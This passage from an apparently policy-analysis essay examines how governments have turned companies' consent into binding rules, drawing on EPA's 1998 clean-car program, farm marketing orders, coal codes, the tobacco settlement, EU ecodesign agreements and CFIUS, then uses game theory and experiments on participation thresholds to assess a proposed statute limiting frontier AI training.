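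Vice President Al Gore launched the program at the White House on February 12, before the carmakers' deadline passed, according to EPA's *Vice President Gore Launches Cleaner Car for America* (1998). The finding took effect on March 2 and appeared a week later in the Federal Register as EPA's *Control of Air Pollution From New Motor Vehicles* (1998).

### The four states that declined

Seven of the 13 northeastern governments had adopted California's standards or, in Maine's case, nearly had. Four of those seven refused to join, while all six governments without a California-style program joined.

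Officials in New York and Massachusetts had objected to EPA's 1997 proposal, according to EPA's *Summary and Analysis of Comments* (1997). They argued that EPA had added up emissions for the whole region, and that a state already using California's standards might do worse under the national program. Massachusetts's environmental department calculated that the state's own program would cut its emissions more than the national one. EPA replied that the department had assumed a state could never leave the national program, when it could return to California's standards in model year 2006. The department also seemed to have counted its zero-emission requirement on only one side of the comparison, although Massachusetts could keep that requirement under either program.

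Pennsylvania concluded the opposite about itself. It could not have started a California-style program before model year 2001, and it expected to benefit from cleaner cars arriving from other states.

The four states gave up little by declining. They kept California's standards and the right to follow California if it tightened them, and they would still get cleaner air and cleaner used cars from their neighbors. The carmakers lost some of the uniformity they had wanted, but none gained an advantage over another, since they all faced the same rules in those four states. A developer that stayed outside a training limit, however, would have an advantage over those that accepted it.

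### Enforcement

Once the program was in effect, EPA could enforce its standards like any other federal car standards. The central requirement limited the average emissions of all the cars a company sold. For model year 1999 in the Northeast, a carmaker's cars and lightest trucks could emit an average of 0.148 grams per mile of non-methane organic gases, which help form ozone. The limit became stricter over time and applied to the rest of the country, except California, from model year 2001. A company could sell some dirtier models if cleaner ones balanced them, and could bank or trade credits for doing better than the limit. A company that left the program still had to make up any shortfall, and cars already certified under the program still had to meet its standards.

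EPA maintained that the states' promises would be just as enforceable. When EPA approves a regulation as part of a state's air-quality plan, the regulation becomes federal law. If a state later tried to enforce California's standards alone, its new rule would conflict with its federally approved promise, and a carmaker could ask a federal court to declare the rule preempted. In effect, the nine governments had agreed in advance that federal law would preempt some of their future laws. Several commenters disputed this legal theory, and EPA conceded that the outcome of any real case would depend on the facts.

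### The off-ramps

The parties could leave only for listed reasons. Carmakers, for example, could leave if EPA changed certain core standards in a way the rule did not allow.

| Event | Who could leave | How long the exit stayed open |
|---|---|---|
| A state stopped accepting the program, failed to adopt adequate regulations, or adopted a new zero-emission requirement | Carmakers | Until the state corrected the problem |
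| EPA failed to answer a carmaker's request about high-sulfur gasoline within 60 days | The carmaker that asked | 180 days, or until EPA answered |
| A state or another carmaker validly left | Carmakers | 30 days |
| A carmaker validly left | States | Three months |
| EPA found that the program no longer cut emissions as much as state adoption of California's standards | States | Three months |

A carmaker's withdrawal could take effect in the next model year, but a state's withdrawal took at least two years because section 177 guarantees carmakers that much notice.

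EPA designed the consequences so that a state that broke its promise would mainly hurt itself. If a state stopped accepting the national program, carmakers could sell cars there that met only the older, weaker federal standards, starting with the next model year. The state would have to wait at least two years to enforce California's standards, and in the meantime it could not count the cleaner cars toward its air-quality obligations. For example, a state that broke its promise in 1999 and reversed itself in 2000 would not get the cleaner fleet back until model year 2003.

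No single departure ended the program, but one could lead to others. If one carmaker left because a state broke its commitments, every other carmaker could leave within 30 days, and every state that had kept its commitments could leave within three months. EPA thought such a series of departures unlikely. It did not try to determine how many would end the program and left the remaining parties to decide whether to continue.

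Sulfur in gasoline can interfere with emission controls, and the carmakers asked for the right to leave the program if EPA rejected a solution they believed was justified. EPA saw that this would let a company dictate the outcome or leave, so it allowed a carmaker to leave over sulfur only if EPA failed to consider its request and reply in writing. AI developers might ask for a similar exit, triggered when a regulator rejects a request to change how it measures computation. Requiring the regulator to reply with reasons would protect developers from being ignored while leaving the decision to the regulator.

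States could not leave the program on the grounds that California had tightened its standards. EPA reasoned that everyone knew California might do this and should weigh the possibility before signing. California adopted stricter standards in November 1998, starting with model year 2004, but the nine governments had already promised not to enforce such standards until model year 2006.

That promise depended on EPA issuing mandatory standards at least as strict as the program's by December 15, 2000. If the agency missed the deadline, both sides' commitments would end two years early, and carmakers could return to the old federal standards in model year 2004 wherever California's did not apply. EPA had rejected this clause in June 1997 because a missed deadline would return the country to weaker standards. It later accepted the clause because the carmakers and the states both wanted it. It also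 doubted that companies would go back to older technology once they had converted their factories and advertised cleaner cars. EPA issued the mandatory standards, known as Tier 2, in February 2000 and phased them in from model year 2004, replacing the voluntary limits.

### What the program achieved

EPA forecast the program's benefits in 1997. It compared emissions in the Northeast under the national program with emissions if only the seven states that had adopted or nearly adopted California's standards applied them. The figures are in tons per summer weekday and cover all highway vehicles in the region.

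| Year | Pollutant | State programs | National program | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | Organic gases | 1,573 | 1,499 | −5% |
| 2005 | Nitrogen oxides | 2,526 | 2,403 | −5% |
| 2007 | Organic gases | 1,480 | 1,366 | −8% |
| 2007 | Nitrogen oxides | 2,427 | 2,226 | −8% |
| 2015 | Organic gases | 1,386 | 1,148 | −17% |
| 2015 | Nitrogen oxides | 2,367 | 1,899 | −20% |

EPA assumed in the forecast that all 13 governments would join the program, but four declined. The resulting error is probably small, because those four kept California's standards.

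The 2015 figures are harder to accept. EPA said it assumed in both scenarios that equally strict federal standards would arrive by about model year 2005. The two fleets should then have become more alike as older cars were scrapped, yet the gap between them more than triples from 2005 to 2015. Elsewhere the agency describes the comparison fleet as cars meeting the old federal standards and mentions no end date. Applying the old standards throughout would explain the widening gap, but it would also exaggerate the program's long-run benefit. The 2005 figures depend much less on this assumption.

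A larger doubt is whether cars would have become cleaner without the program. Environmental groups reminded EPA that the industry had already promised California a cleaner national car. If the large carmakers had kept that promise, most of the country would have had similar cars from 2001 anyway. The program would then have added two earlier model years in the Northeast, coverage of smaller carmakers, and standards that EPA could enforce. These effects are hard to separate in later smog measurements because the program began nationally on the date promised to California, and Tier 2 followed three years later.

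The cars were much cleaner than the federal standards required, and EPA advertised a 70 percent improvement. Reuters' figures, which DieselNet carried, are consistent with that. Existing cars emitted about 3 percent as much pollution as cars built before regulation, and the new ones would emit 1 percent, a cut of about two-thirds.

The carmakers mainly gained several years of predictable and largely uniform standards. They avoided California's program in Connecticut, New Jersey and Rhode Island, and six other governments agreed not to impose it on them before model year 2006. In return, they accepted limits in the Northeast five model years before EPA could have imposed any there, and limits elsewhere three years before it could have. The nine governments got cleaner cars, including those arriving from other states, without running their own programs. They gave up the power to enforce California's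 standards for the length of the deal, including the stricter ones California adopted eight months after the deal began. States outside the Northeast received the cleaner cars from 2001 without promising anything.

The carmakers got relief only from governments that had agreed to give it, and only for a fixed period. Under the five-developer statute, Congress would override the laws of every state, including those that objected, and developers would not need to offer the states anything.

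## Other methods of turning firms' consent into binding rules

EPA could insist on 23 signatures because every carmaker on its list eventually wanted the program. In most industries, at least one company would rather stay out. Governments have dealt with such companies by letting other companies outvote them, taxing them, making them set money aside, or threatening the whole industry with regulation.

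### A vote that binds the minority

A farm marketing order is a federal regulation that limits how much of a crop companies may sell, controls its grade or size, or sets a minimum price for milk. The Agricultural Marketing Agreement Act of 1937 gave these orders roughly their present form, and the Supreme Court upheld them in 1939. The orders bind handlers, the companies that buy from growers and then pack, process or ship the crop.

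Before issuing an order, the secretary of agriculture must hold a hearing and find that the order would serve the act's purposes. According to the U.S. Code's *Orders* (2006), handlers of at least 50 percent of the volume must then sign an agreement with the same terms, and at least two-thirds of the growers must approve the order. For California citrus, the thresholds are 80 percent of the volume and three-fourths of the growers. Once the order takes effect, it also binds the handlers that refused to sign.

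Growers can usually reach two-thirds approval by either headcount or volume. If 70 of 100 growers approve, they can carry the vote even if they grow only a quarter of the crop. If ten large growers produce 70 percent of the crop, they can carry it alone. A cooperative's approval counts as the approval of all its members, so its board alone may decide the result.

Handlers have less power than their 50 percent threshold suggests, because the secretary can still issue the order if they refuse to sign. The secretary must first find that their refusal tends to frustrate the act's purposes and that the order is the only practical way to advance the growers' interests. Growers must still approve the order by the same majorities, so they have a veto even though an order cannot regulate them as growers. They vote on limits that fall on other businesses, usually in the hope of better prices.

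For a few products, Congress did give the regulated companies a veto. An order on grapefruit for canning or freezing can take effect only if the processors of more than half the volume favor it, and the same is true of cherries, apples and cranberries. For peanuts, by contrast, a provision in the U.S. Code required handlers who had not signed the secretary's agreement to submit to its inspections, meet its quality rules and pay most of its fees, without any separate order.

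A handler that violates an order commits an offense. In 2006 the fine was between $50 and $5,000 for each violation, and each day counted as a separate violation. A handler that thinks an order is unlawful can petition the secretary and then go to court. It owes no penalty for the period when the secretary is considering a petition made in good faith.

A vote of this kind would solve one problem with the five-developer statute. If four signatures were enough to bind all five companies, the fifth would gain nothing by refusing. But the AI industry has so few companies that a vote could be dominated by the largest. If Congress set the threshold at half of all frontier training computation, two developers might reach it together and choose a limit that hurt their smaller rivals more than themselves. The farm law reduces this danger by requiring approval from growers, who are outside the regulated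 group. An AI statute would need approval from a similar outside group, and there is no obvious candidate.

### A tax that members could avoid

In the 1920s and early 1930s, American soft-coal companies undercut one another's prices, and miners' wages suffered. In 1933 President Franklin Roosevelt approved an industry code with minimum prices. A company that broke the code lost its membership and the right to display the Blue Eagle, the emblem of the federal recovery program. This penalty was too weak, and by early 1935 the minimum prices had all but collapsed, according to *Efforts to Regulate the Bituminous Coal Industry prior to 1937* (Fisher and James, 1955).

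Congress then used a tax to get producers to accept the code. In August, the U.S. Congress (1935) passed an act that taxed every producer 15 percent of the price of its coal at the mine but credited 90 percent of the tax to producers that accepted and obeyed the code. The Supreme Court struck down the act in May 1936 because of its labor provisions, before the new coal commission was fully operating. The U.S. Congress (1937) passed a new act that dropped those provisions and raised the cost of staying out of the code. The table shows what each act would have charged on a ton of coal at an illustrative price of $2.

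| | 1935 act | 1937 act |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on all producers | 15% of the price | 1 cent a ton |
| Treatment of members | 90% credit | Exempt from a second tax of 19.5% |
| A member pays | 3 cents | 1 cent |
| A non-member pays | 30 cents | 40 cents |

Under the 1937 act, a producer outside the code could ignore the minimum price but gained little by doing so. If it charged the same price as its competitors, it lost almost a fifth of its revenue to the tax, and if it charged less, it earned even less per ton. In *The Bituminous Coal Act of 1937*, Fisher and James (1955) describe membership as voluntary in theory and obligatory in practice. Nine days after issuing the code in June 1937, the commission reported that 96 percent of producers had accepted it.

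The code had no participation threshold. Each producer joined by signing a standard form, so no company could hold up the code for the others by refusing. Members elected the district boards that proposed minimum prices. The 1937 act protected members from antitrust law when they followed the code. AI developers might need similar protection, since competitors that agree to limit their output can violate antitrust law.

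Both coal acts let a producer accept the code and still challenge its constitutionality. EPA did nearly the opposite in the clean-car program by making carmakers declare their support for its legal authority. The coal approach makes signing less risky for a company, but the government can get every company to sign and still be sued by one of them.

Congress also used government purchases as leverage. The 1935 act barred federal agencies from buying coal from mines that did not comply, and federal contractors had to promise to buy only from code members. Under a similar rule for AI, refusing to comply would cost a developer with large government contracts much more than one that sells mainly to consumers.

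Getting coal producers to join was much quicker than regulating them. Officials had to set hundreds of thousands of prices for different mines, markets and sizes of coal, and lasting minimum prices took effect only in October 1940. An AI statute could face similar delays if developers agreed to a training limit before regulators had decided how to measure computation.

Fisher and James (1955) report in *Enforcement, Adjustment, and Revision* that regulators ordered 198 coal producers to stop violations and revoked 139 memberships between October 1940 and August 1943, when the act expired. Expelled producers could rejoin by paying 39 percent of the value of the coal they had sold in violation, twice the ordinary tax, and 69 did. Most of the fines were under $1,000, and the coal involved was worth about 0.01 percent of the industry's output in 1941 and 1942.

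That last figure may overstate compliance, because it leaves out violations that regulators handled only with an order to stop and any they never found. Demand for coal was also strong during the war, and the regulators acknowledged that producers might have had more reason to cut prices in a weaker market. The coal code is therefore good evidence that companies will sign to avoid a heavy tax, but weaker evidence that they will obey when obeying is expensive.

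Congress could tax frontier developers' revenue and exempt those that accept a training limit. Unlike the five-developer statute, this tax would make refusal expensive from the first day. A developer might still refuse if it expected to earn more from a larger model than it would pay in tax, and such developers are the most important ones to limit.

### A contract backed by state law

In the 1990s most American states sued the cigarette companies to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. In June 1997 the largest companies and a group of state attorneys general proposed a national settlement. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years and accept strict limits on advertising, including an end to billboards and cartoon characters. In return, Congress would end the states' lawsuits, bar class actions and cap the damages the companies might pay each year.

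The First Amendment protects commercial advertising, so courts might well have struck down the broadest advertising limits if Congress had imposed them without the companies' consent. The negotiators therefore planned for the companies to accept those limits in binding agreements alongside the statute.

In Congress, a bill sponsored by Senator John McCain raised the payments to about $516 billion, and the companies withdrew their support in April 1998. Senators then voted to remove the cap on damages, which was the main thing the bill still offered the industry. On June 17 the bill's supporters won 57 votes to end debate, three short of the 60 needed, and the bill failed.

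The tobacco companies agreed to a proposal that senators could still amend, so they could not be sure of getting what they had bargained for. EPA had avoided this problem by finishing its rule before asking anyone to sign. AI developers that negotiate a training limit before Congress votes on relief from state law would be in the same position as the tobacco companies.

In November 1998 the four largest tobacco companies settled with 46 states without an act of Congress. Under this Master Settlement Agreement, they promised about $206 billion over the first 25 years and gave up billboards, cartoon characters and most branded merchandise. They got less in return than the 1997 proposal had offered, because the states dropped only their own claims and individual smokers could still sue. Courts in each state entered the main restrictions as consent decrees, court orders that the parties have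 agreed to. If a company breaks one, the state can ask a judge directly to enforce it.

The agreement also set a participation threshold for the states. The first payments stayed in escrow until 80 percent of the states, together due 80 percent of the money, had completed their court approvals. The states met this threshold in November 1999. If they had not met it by June 30, 2000, the money would have become available to the states that were ready, so a few slow states could not have delayed payment to the others past that date.

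Four companies had signed, but dozens of smaller ones had not and could now undercut them because they made no settlement payments. The negotiators used two measures to counter this. Under the first, a small company that joined within about 90 days owed nothing on sales up to its 1998 market share, or 125 percent of its 1997 share if that was higher. A company that joined later paid on every cigarette it sold, which made waiting costly.

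Second, the agreement included a model law for states to enact. It required every company outside the settlement to deposit money in escrow for each cigarette it sold, in case the state later sued it and won. The deposit rose from about 19 cents a pack to about 38 cents by 2007, before inflation adjustments. The company kept the interest and could recover the deposit after 25 years. States had a strong reason to pass this law. The signatories could reduce their payments if they lost too much of the market to outsiders, but not their payments to a state that had enacted the law and enforced it diligently.

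The model law refunded any deposit above what the state would have received if the company had joined the settlement. Because settlement payments depended on national sales and each state got a fixed share of them, a company that sold all its cigarettes in one small state could recover nearly everything it had deposited. States later amended their laws to close this loophole.

Even without the flaw, the escrow law equalized only costs. A company that stayed outside the settlement had to set money aside, but it never accepted the advertising limits. This was tolerable for cigarettes because the outsiders were small and the largest advertisers had signed. A training limit would need more than an escrow payment, since a single developer could defeat its purpose by paying the money and training a larger model.

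### Agreements that keep regulation away

The European Union sets ecodesign rules on matters such as how much energy a product uses and whether owners can repair it. Manufacturers can propose their own agreement in place of a regulation. Under the Ecodesign for Sustainable Products Regulation of 2024, the companies that sign must account for at least 80 percent of units sold. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, then decides whether the agreement is a valid alternative.

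This threshold works the opposite way from the one in the five-developer statute. If enough manufacturers sign, the Commission holds off on a binding rule, but if too few do, it can regulate all of them. A company that breaks the agreement is not fined for it, but the whole group may lose the agreement and face a regulation instead. Until then, manufacturers that did not sign, which can hold up to 20 percent of the market, have no obligations under the agreement.

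The agreement on printers and copiers had a mixed record. In January 2013 the Commission accepted it in place of regulation under the earlier ecodesign directive, which required participation by a "large majority" of the sector. The main manufacturers had promised that 90 percent of their new models would meet an established energy-efficiency standard. Officials later wanted the industry to do more about waste, including reusing ink and toner cartridges. In March 2020 the Commission gave the industry six months to produce an ambitious new agreement or face regulation. It found the industry's proposals inadequate and turned to binding rules in its 2022 work plan.

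So the manufacturers had nine years without a regulation, plus the time officials took to prepare one. A threat of regulation is credible only if the regulator can act soon after an agreement fails. Congress could avoid such a delay for AI by passing a ban that starts by default, and could apply the same ban if developers later broke their agreement. A sales threshold would also be a poor test of whether an AI agreement covers enough developers. If one printer maker stays out, its printers use somewhat more electricity, but a developer with a tiny share of AI sales could still train a very dangerous model.

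### Promises with and without sanctions

The American chemical industry has tried making serious promises without sanctions behind them. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade group, adopted Responsible Care, a set of environmental and safety codes that every member had to accept. In its first decade the program did not require outside audits, and the association did not expel members for failing to follow the codes.

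King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, compared members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996. Their data covered roughly 3,600 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies and came from the federal Toxics Release Inventory, in which factories report their emissions of listed chemicals. They weighted the emissions by toxicity, estimated how much a facility of a given size and type would normally emit, and scored each company by how far its facilities were above or below that level.

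Members of Responsible Care polluted more than comparable non-members and improved more slowly after the program began. Emissions fell across the industry, so the association could truthfully report progress by its members, but the program did not appear to be the cause. King and Lenox argued that poor performers could join to benefit from the program's reputation without improving.

Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. Large, heavily polluting companies had the most to gain from a better public image, and they might have improved slowly with or without the program. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) tried to correct for this in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants. They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Both studies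 rely on emissions that the companies reported themselves, but neither supports the idea that the early program reduced pollution. The association began requiring independent certification of members in the 2000s.

Companies make much firmer promises to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a group of federal agencies that reviews foreign investments in American businesses for security risks. If the committee finds a risk, it can negotiate a mitigation agreement in which the companies promise, for example, to keep certain data in the United States. A former CFIUS official writes in Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward* that the law requires such an agreement to be effective, verifiable, and possible to monitor and enforce.

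These requirements address different defects. A promise to protect data is ineffective if it covers the wrong data, and a promise to delete data is unverifiable if no outsider can inspect the servers. The wording matters too, because a company that says it believes it should do something has not broken its word if it never does it. The former official says government lawyers would strike "believe" and "should" from a CFIUS agreement, but both words appear in the 2026 White House accord with AI companies.

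T-Mobile, which is controlled by a German company, signed a CFIUS agreement in 2018 over its purchase of Sprint. The committee later found that T-Mobile had failed to prevent unauthorized access to sensitive data and had been slow to report some incidents. In 2024 the committee announced a $60 million penalty. It could penalize T-Mobile because the agreement contained specific duties and federal law authorized fines for breaking them.

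CFIUS can get such terms because the companies want their deal to go through and the president can block it. A frontier developer needs no comparable clearance to begin a training run, so Congress would have to create similar leverage before it could expect promises as firm as T-Mobile's.

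## How participation thresholds change the incentive to accept

The escrow law for cigarettes, the tax on coal and the threat of ecodesign rules all made staying outside an agreement less attractive to companies. A participation threshold can do the same without a tax or a threat, because one company's refusal may keep the rule from taking effect for anyone. A game with five firms shows when this incentive is enough and when a legislature has to add something else.

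### Five firms and a costly limit

Five firms each decide whether to accept a limit on AI training. Accepting costs a firm 3, because it gives up some profitable models. Each acceptance also makes a disastrous accident less likely, which is worth 1 to every firm, including the one that accepts. If all five accept, each gains 5, pays 3 and ends up 2 better off.

If the limit binds each firm as soon as it signs, no firm signs. A firm that accepts gives up 3 and gains only 1 from its own restraint, so it loses 2 whatever the others do.

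Now suppose the limit binds no firm until all five have accepted. Once four have accepted, the fifth gets 2 if it accepts and 0 if it refuses, because the rule can't take effect without it. The same is true of every other firm, so none of them can free-ride.

With a threshold of four, the four firms that accept gain 1 each, while the fifth gains 4 because it accepts no limits. The fifth won't join, since joining would cut its gain to 2. None of the four will leave, since the rule would then fail and the firm that left would lose its gain of 1.

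| Threshold | Firms that accept | Gain for each accepter | Gain for each outsider | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Three | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Four | 4 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Five | 5 | 2 | – | 10 |

With a threshold of three, the accepters only break even, and any small extra cost would put them off.

Economists developed this kind of analysis largely for environmental treaties, most of which have a participation threshold. *The Endogenous Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* (McEvoy, Cherry and Stranlund, 2011) cites a convention protecting the north-east Atlantic that needed all 13 parties. In 1994 Scott Barrett found that a treaty that has to enforce itself may keep only a small group of signatories. *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games* (Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl, 2009) connects this result to earlier work on cartels.

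Suppose the five-firm game has no formal threshold, but the firms that sign can meet afterwards and drop the limit if they don't benefit from it. A group of five won't last, since one firm can leave knowing that the other four will keep the limit because they each still gain 1 from it. A group of four will last, because if one firm left, the remaining three would only break even and have no reason to continue. A formal threshold of five prevents the group from shrinking, because the limit cannot stay in force with only four firms.

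Later researchers studied where the threshold should be and who would choose it. Black, Levi and de Meza (1993), in *Creating a good atmosphere*, found that the best ratification threshold for a climate treaty varies fairly little with circumstances. They also found that having many countries may improve a treaty's prospects, which is discouraging for an industry with only a few frontier developers. Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009), in *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, let the countries in their model choose the threshold themselves. The threshold then holds together a coalition of some countries, while others stay out.

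McEvoy and colleagues ask which threshold a party would vote for if it did not know whether it would end up inside the agreement. In the five-firm game, a threshold of five gives every firm a payoff of 2. A threshold of four gives a firm a four-in-five chance of 1 and a one-in-five chance of 4, an average of 1.6. A firm with no special advantage should therefore prefer five, while one confident of staying outside should prefer four. A developer that lobbies for a lower threshold may therefore be planning to refuse the limits.

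### The competition to stay out

With a threshold of four, the result depends on how the firms decide. If they choose publicly, one after another, the first can refuse, and the rule will then take effect only if the other four all accept. McEvoy, in *Not It*, shows that in such games the first firms to decide should refuse until only as many remain as the rule needs. A developer could try to gain the same advantage by announcing, before Congress passes the statute, that it will never sign.

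Sealed acceptances, all opened on the same day, would remove the advantage of moving first, but then too many firms might refuse. If the five firms are identical and cannot coordinate, the equilibrium is for each to accept with probability two-thirds, because accepting and refusing then yield the same average gain. The chance that at least four of the five accept would be only about 46 percent. The average gain would be 0.8 per firm, less than half of what a threshold of five offers.

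Firms can also raise the threshold if the law lets them attach conditions to their acceptance. If four firms each accept on condition that all five do, a statutory threshold of four becomes five in practice. But the fifth firm may not believe them, because once it has refused, the four would do better to drop the condition and take their gain of 1. The large carmakers dropped their condition in the clean-car program.

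### Why everyone might refuse

Even with a threshold of five, refusal by every firm is a stable outcome. If a firm expects two others to refuse, its own acceptance makes no difference, so it may as well refuse. Every firm could reason this way and refuse, even though they all want the rule.

Tabarrok (1998), in *The private provision of public goods via dominant assurance contracts*, uses the example of a town that must build a six-foot dike to stop a flood. A resident may stay home because he expects too few others to come, which would waste his work, or because he expects enough others to come without him. An assurance contract, under which nobody has to work unless enough people agree to help, prevents wasted work. If the contract takes effect only when everyone in town agrees, it also prevents free-riding. But if agreeing takes even a little effort, such as walking to the town hall, a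 resident who expects others to stay away will stay away too.

Even if the rule never starts, accepting it would require a frontier developer to go through legal review and risk telling investors that it is willing to slow down. Tabarrok's solution is a dominant assurance contract, which pays those who accepted if the contract fails. Suppose the government pays each accepter in the five-firm game 0.1 if the rule fails to start. Under a threshold of five, a firm that accepts gets 2 instead of 0 if all the others accept, and 0.1 instead of 0 if any of them refuses. Accepting is better in every case, so all five should accept and the government should never have to pay.

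The payment has to be small. If it were more than 2.5, four accepters would together collect more from failure than the 10 that all five firms gain from success, and they could profitably bribe the fifth to refuse. The payment also doesn't stop firms from competing to be the outsider. With a threshold of four, it rules out universal refusal, but a firm that expects the other four to accept still gets 4 by refusing and only 2 by accepting.

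Cato Unbound's *Making Markets Work Better* (2017) cites an experiment by Cason and Zubrickas in which dominant assurance contracts increased the supply of public goods. The contracts work less well when the organizer does not know how much each party values the result. In Tabarrok's example, values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and the organizer sets the terms to maximize profit. The contract then succeeds only half the time, even if the good costs nothing to produce. A government would not seek a profit and could offer better terms, but it too would have to guess how much each developer valued the limit. *Scaling laws for dominant assurance contracts*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this difficulty prevents such contracts from raising much money in most realistic conditions.

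Another possible remedy is to treat silence as acceptance. McEvoy notes that new World Health Organization regulations bind each member state unless it explicitly rejects them. Under a statute that worked this way, five inactive firms would bring the rule into force instead of blocking it. However, a court might doubt that a company had consented to a costly limit by doing nothing.

### A firm with higher costs

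Suppose the limit would cost one of the five firms 6 instead of 3, perhaps because its business depends on training the largest models. If all five accepted, this firm would gain 5 at a cost of 6, so it refuses, and a threshold of five fails. The other four could pay it more than 1 to accept. They would pay up to 8 between them, so the firm has good reason to ask for much more than its actual loss of 1. The others also have a reason to claim that the limit would cost them 6.

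With a threshold of four, the rule can take effect without the high-cost firm, which will refuse whatever the others do. If the other four know this, each knows that the rule will fail without it, so none can expect to benefit by staying out. When those four accept, they gain 1 each and the high-cost firm gains 4, for a total of 8. If the high-cost firm also joined, the total would fall to 7, because its acceptance is worth 5 to the industry and costs 6. A government would also count the benefit to the public, and if the firm's acceptance were worth more than 1 to the public, the government should pay it to join.

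This works only if exactly one firm has high costs. If two do, a threshold of four also fails, and if none do, the firms again compete to stay outside. The government therefore needs some idea of each firm's costs before it sets the threshold, but the firms know those costs better than it does.

### Relief, penalties and threats

Under the five-developer statute, every firm gets relief from state law once the rule starts. If this relief is worth 3 to each firm, all of them have more reason to want the rule to start. The expensive firm would now accept under a threshold of five, because it would gain 2 instead of losing 1. But under a threshold of four, the outsider would still free-ride, because it gets 7 by staying out and would get only 5 by joining.

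If only firms that accept get relief, the fifth firm gets 5 by joining and 4 by staying out. In this game, such relief stops free-riding if it is worth more than 2, which is the amount a firm otherwise saves by staying out and two-thirds of what the limit costs. If each firm got that relief on signing, all of them would accept even without a threshold. Relief from today's modest state laws may well be worth less than two-thirds of the limit's cost.

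It also matters whom the threat of regulation affects. Segerson and Miceli modeled agreements that polluters accept because a legislature might otherwise act in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), and developed the theory in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). Their regulator negotiates with a single firm or with one representative of an industry, as Segerson and Wu (2006) point out. The firm compares the cost of the agreement with the expected cost of legislation. If a law would cost it 8 units and has a 50 percent chance of passing, it should accept a voluntary limit that costs up to 4. If the chance is 10 percent, it should accept a limit that costs no more than 0.8. A firm might also offer a modest voluntary limit early to make the law less likely to pass.

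When several firms face a threat against their whole industry, each hopes that the others will prevent it. Dawson and Segerson (2003) examined this free-rider problem in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*. The table shows a firm's gain from accepting, followed by its gain from refusing, with a threshold of four and each incentive added separately.

| Added incentive | Nobody else accepts | Three others accept | Four others accept |
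|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 4 |
| Relief worth 3 for every firm if the rule starts | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 7 |
| Relief worth 3 for accepters only if the rule starts | 0 / 0 | 4 / 0 | 5 / 4 |
| Payment of 0.1 to accepters if the rule fails | 0.1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 4 |
| Penalty of 3 on every firm if the rule fails | −3 / −3 | 1 / −3 | 2 / 4 |
| Penalty of 3 on each firm that refuses | 0 / −3 | 1 / −3 | 2 / 1 |

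Only the penalty on refusers gives a firm a reason to accept in all three situations. The coal tax of 1937 penalized refusers, and nearly every producer joined. The European Commission's threat against printer makers was closer to the penalty on every firm. Congress could also get firms to accept in every case without penalizing anyone, by offering relief only to firms that accept and paying them a small amount if the rule fails.

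Segerson's *Voluntary Pollution Control under Threat of Regulation* (2018) cites several scholars who think voluntary programs work best when backed by a strong threat. In the game, a strong threat is not enough if the penalty falls on everyone. Even a penalty of 30 on the whole industry would leave the fifth firm choosing between 2 and 4 once the other four had accepted.

### What people did in experiments

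Kosfeld and colleagues tested a similar game at the University of Amsterdam with 164 people, 88 of whom could form an organization that bound its members. They played in groups of four for 20 rounds. In each round, every player received 20 points and could keep them or contribute to a common fund. For each point contributed, the fund paid every player 0.4 points in one version of the game and 0.65 in the other. Players who could form an organization first said whether they would join, knowing that members had to contribute all their points. The volunteers then learned how many had volunteered, and the organization formed only if all of them agreed to go ahead.

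An organization needed three members to be profitable in the 0.4 version and two in the 0.65 version. Most of the organizations that formed included all four players, whereas the standard theory predicts organizations of exactly the minimum profitable size, with everyone else free-riding.

| | 0.4 version | 0.65 version |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations that formed, as a share of those that players proposed | 43% | 61% |
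| Share of these that included all four players | 83% | 68% |
| Went ahead when three volunteered | 23% | 37% |
| Went ahead when all four volunteered | 69% | 91% |

The option to form an organization more than doubled average contributions in the 0.4 version, from 5.0 points to 10.6. In the 0.65 version they rose only from 12.4 to 14.1, a difference that could be due to chance.

Kosfeld and colleagues think fairness explains why volunteers so often rejected smaller organizations. In the 0.4 version, three members would each have ended the round with at least 23.3 points, more than the 20 they started with, but the outsider could have had 44. In the model they use, players are less satisfied when others earn more than they do, and those who mind this enough will give up money to prevent it.

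Fairness may explain less than this comparison suggests, because players in groups without an organization still contributed something. In the 0.4 version, they gave an average of 4.2 points each and ended with about 22.5, so players gave up little by rejecting a three-member organization. In the 0.65 version, players in groups without an organization ended with an average of about 33.6 points, while two members acting alone could each count on only 25, so rejecting an organization that small often made financial sense regardless of fairness.

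McEvoy and colleagues let the players choose the threshold. Their 72 participants played in groups of six for 20 rounds and voted on how many had to join. In half the groups, every contribution was valuable, so it was best for all six to join. These groups chose a threshold of six in 72 percent of rounds, and a coalition formed most of the time. In the other groups, contributions after the third added nothing, so three members were enough. These groups formed a coalition in slightly more than half of the rounds, and the efficient coalition of three in 23 percent.

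Even when a group voted for a threshold of three, the three-member coalition formed only about half the time. With equal payoffs, each member would have earned 13.5 instead of 10, while outsiders would have earned 23.5. Players could see one another's decisions as they made them, so the coalitions probably didn't fail because players were confused about whether the group needed one more member. The journal version, *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), concludes that players often blocked profitable coalitions deliberately.

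In *Not It*, McEvoy tested the competition to stay out. Eighty people played in groups of ten for 13 rounds, with 60 seconds to join or openly refuse. With a threshold of three, coalitions formed in 96 percent of rounds, and most of the early decisions were to join. With a threshold of six, coalitions formed in 62 percent of rounds, and at least half of the players refused at each of the first four turns. Joining also cost more in the second version, which made free-riding more rewarding, so the result does not show how much of the change came from the threshold.

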